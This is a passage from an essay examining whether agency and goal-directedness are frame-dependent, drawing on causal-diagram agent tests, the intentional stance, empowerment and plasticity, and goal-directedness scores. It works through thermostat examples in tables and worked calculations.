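The paper calls its argument purely philosophical and leaves a formal definition of frames, and a proof, to later work. A proof would have to establish more than the paper's separate claims do, because they cover only "nearly all" agents or "many" systems, or say only that some cases exist. Agency requires all four conditions, so a system that fails one of them in every frame isn't an agent in any frame. For example, a box that always sends the same signal can't count as adaptive by any standard. An observer may need a frame to ask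 whether the box is an agent, but the answer is the same in every frame.

The claim about goals comes closest to being proved. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) prove that every system in their framework fits at least one combination of beliefs and a goal. If the system is deterministic, its actual behaviour is the only optimal behaviour for at least one such combination. For a thermostat, one such combination includes the belief that it will lose all chance of success if it ever sends a signal other than the one it actually sends. McGregor and colleagues doubt that such an attribution would ever help explain anything, but their framework can't yet rank one attribution above another.

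### Reversing the heater

For the source of action, the paper relies on earlier work on causal diagrams. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

Their test gives each variable in a causal diagram a mechanism, which specifies how the variable depends on its causes. The experimenter changes one mechanism and checks whether another responds. The response must also disappear when the responding variable no longer affects anything, because adapting would then make no difference.

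Suppose a room starts at 19 or 21 degrees with equal probability. The thermostat's signal is on at 19 and off at 21. "On" warms the room by one degree and "off" lets it cool by one, so the room always ends at 20. The causal diagram is

starting temperature → signal → final temperature,

with another arrow from the starting temperature directly to the final one.

Now someone rewires the heater so that it runs when the signal is off. The installed thermostat keeps its rule, and the room ends at 18 or 22. Since the signal's mechanism didn't change, the test finds no agent. But if the engineers had known about the rewiring before they designed the thermostat, they would have reversed its rule, and the room would still end at 20. When the signal's mechanism includes the design process, the test finds an agent that chooses the signal to control the final temperature.

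| What the diagram covers | Rule with the normal heater | Rule with the rewired heater | Agent found |
|---|---|---|---|
| The installed thermostat | On when cold | On when cold | No |
| The thermostat and its design process | On when cold | On when warm | Yes |

Kenton and colleagues accept both results. They regard it as an insight that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

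Omitting a variable can also change which part of the system seems to decide. In their example, a designer's blueprint determines how a thermometer is built, and therefore whether its reading is correct. The first three rows of this table are theirs, and the fourth follows from the test, which requires one mechanism to respond to another.

| Variables in the diagram | What makes the decision | What it aims at |
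|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correctness | Blueprint | Correctness |
| Thermometer, correctness | Thermometer | Correctness |
| Blueprint, thermometer | Blueprint | Thermometer |
| Thermometer | Nothing | Nothing |

Coarser diagrams can also contain fewer agents. In one common training method, an "actor" chooses actions and a "critic" estimates how good they are. The full diagram contains two agents with different goals, but a coarser diagram of the same program contains only one.

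MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, point out that the modeller must also choose which variables count as mechanisms, because the theory doesn't determine this. For a mouse looking for cheese, the test finds an agent if the diagram labels some variables as mechanisms and no agent if it labels none, although the two diagrams describe essentially the same causal model.

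The heater example supports the frame argument less than it may seem to. One row of its table shows whether the installed box adapts, and the other shows whether the box and its makers, taken together, adapt. Observers who prefer different diagrams can agree on both results and disagree only about which system to call the agent. The choice of mechanisms is a more serious problem, because the test's result for the same mouse depends on which mechanisms are chosen.

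### Does a score measure the system?

Rajcic and Søgaard go further and conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score describes a relation between a system and the framework used to model it, and researchers who look for intentional behaviour will find it.

One of their arguments is that goals can be specified in more or less detail. A tennis player who wins a match may have wanted only to win, or to win by a certain margin. Similarly, a thermostat's goal might be to keep the room at 20 degrees or to keep its own sensor at 20. An experiment can decide between these. If someone holds an ice pack against the sensor, the heater stays on even when the room reaches 25, so keeping the sensor at 20 is the better candidate. But no experiment can rule out the attribution McGregor and colleagues construct, because it fits whatever the thermostat does.

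Rajcic and Søgaard also tried to identify a network's goal from its weights. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained classifiers to predict the task from the weights. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard infer that networks don't encode goals directly, but the result may show only that raw weights are hard to interpret. The attention-head swap by Sen Sharma and colleagues suggests that at least some goals can be located inside a network.

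They concede that the scores can be useful if researchers state their assumptions and apply the scores in suitable settings. I would go a little further, because a relation can be objective.

Whether a key fits a lock is a fact about both of them. Similarly, a goal-directedness score depends on both the system and the model used to describe it, and two observers who agree on a model and a set of data will get the same score. Their agreement doesn't settle which model they should use.

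### Relative but not arbitrary

Velocity also depends on a frame. A car that moves at 30 metres per second relative to the road moves at only 10 relative to a bus travelling at 20 in the same direction. Nobody concludes that velocity is in the eye of the beholder, because a simple rule connects the two figures. At everyday speeds,

v′ = v − u,

where v is the velocity in one frame, v′ the velocity in the other, and u the velocity of the second frame relative to the first.

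*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) objects that requiring an outside agent to define a system's boundary leads to an infinite regress, presumably because that agent needs a boundary too. The regress seems harmless, because a person can draw a line around a thermostat before anyone has established that the person is an agent, just as we can measure a car's motion relative to the road before anyone has measured the road's own motion.

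Observers can also make mistakes within a frame. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) measures agency by how much a system's possible actions can change the future outside it, and includes test cases to catch false positives. One is a system with only one possible action, which may look active but controls nothing. Another is a schedule imposed from outside, which looks like choice if the modeller wrongly treats it as an action. A heater on a timer would be an everyday example.

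Some frames also give better predictions than others. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that we take the "intentional stance" towards a system, treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, when this helps us predict what it will do. In the alternative, the physical stance, we predict from the system's physical makeup. Someone who knows that a working thermostat is set to 20 can predict tomorrow's room temperature quite well without knowing the wiring or the weather. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* suggests that we could make this kind of usefulness a rule for choosing frames.

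Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) had already made a similar idea computable in *Agents and Devices*. They describe a system either as a device, by listing its output for each input, or as an agent, by stating what it optimises. They then use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each description from the system's behaviour. Kenton and colleagues object that this doesn't work for very simple systems. A thermostat with two readings and two signals has only four possible rules, so 2 bits can specify its rule, and a description in terms of goals can hardly be much shorter.

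Usefulness also depends on what an observer wants to predict and how much the observer can compute. A repair technician needs the wiring diagram, and someone who could simulate every atom in the house wouldn't need the intentional stance. But observers who want to predict the same thing and have similar computing power can rank frames by how well they predict it, which makes the choice of frame much less arbitrary.

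### Is there a rule for changing descriptions?

A rule like the one for velocity would convert a system's score in one description into its score in another, given how the two descriptions are related. A few such rules exist. MacDermott and colleagues prove that their score stays the same when one adds a constant to the utility function or multiplies it by any nonzero number. The number can be negative, so a thermostat that reliably avoids 20 degrees is as goal-directed as one that reliably seeks it.

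*Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025), by the same sixteen researchers, shows how two measures of influence change when an agent and its environment are swapped. Empowerment is how much an agent's actions can influence its later observations, and plasticity is how much its observations can influence its later actions. The paper proves that an agent's empowerment equals its environment's plasticity, and vice versa, so the swap exchanges the two values.

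This rule is exact, but it concerns influence rather than goals. Abel and colleagues speculate that a system is an agent if and only if both numbers are above zero. If so, their theorem implies that the room is an agent whenever the thermostat is.

MacDermott and colleagues score goal-directedness as the number of bits by which the best prediction from a utility function beats a random guess. A mouse that heads for the cheese four times out of five scores 0.28 bits. The score depends on which variables the utility function can use, but they give only an inequality for how it changes when the variables change. If one variable accounts for all of a decision's influence on another, the score for the first is at least as high as for the second.

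The thermostat example shows why an inequality may be the best possible result. The table compares the working thermostat, with the normal heater, to a broken one whose signal is always on. The scores are in bits, calculated by hand from the definition.

| What the utility function can use | Working | Always on |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the room ends at 20 degrees | 1 | 0 |
| Final temperature | 1 | 1 |
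| Signal | 0 | 1 |
| Starting temperature and signal | 1 | 1 |

The broken thermostat scores 1 bit for the final temperature because it fits the goal of making the room as warm as possible. The working thermostat scores 0 for the signal because it sends "on" and "off" equally often. When the utility function can use both the starting temperature and the signal, every deterministic rule gets the maximum score, so the score can't distinguish between them.

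The final temperature determines whether the room ends at 20, so the score in the second row is never lower than the score in the first, as the inequality requires. But no formula can calculate the first row from only the second row and the choice of which temperatures to merge. Both thermostats score 1 bit for the final temperature, yet merging 18 and 22 into "not 20" leaves the working thermostat's score at 1 bit and lowers the broken one's to 0.

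Attributions of beliefs and goals have a similar problem. In classical utility theory, fairly simple transformations, such as rescaling, relate different representations of the same preferences. McGregor and colleagues report that this doesn't seem to be true in their framework, where two attributions that fit the same behaviour can be very different in character.

Speed alone can't be converted from one frame to another either. Seen from a train moving at 30 metres per second, a car with a speed of 30 is stationary if it is going the same way and moves at 60 if it is going the opposite way. Velocity can be converted because it includes the direction. For goal-directedness, the equivalent of velocity would be a full table of the system's transition probabilities and the probabilities of its starting states. From these, one can calculate the probabilities for a coarser description, by the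 same averaging that gave the wandering token's chance of crossing from left to right, and then calculate the new score. Unlike the conversion of velocity, this can't be reversed, because the coarser table doesn't contain enough information to recover the finer one.
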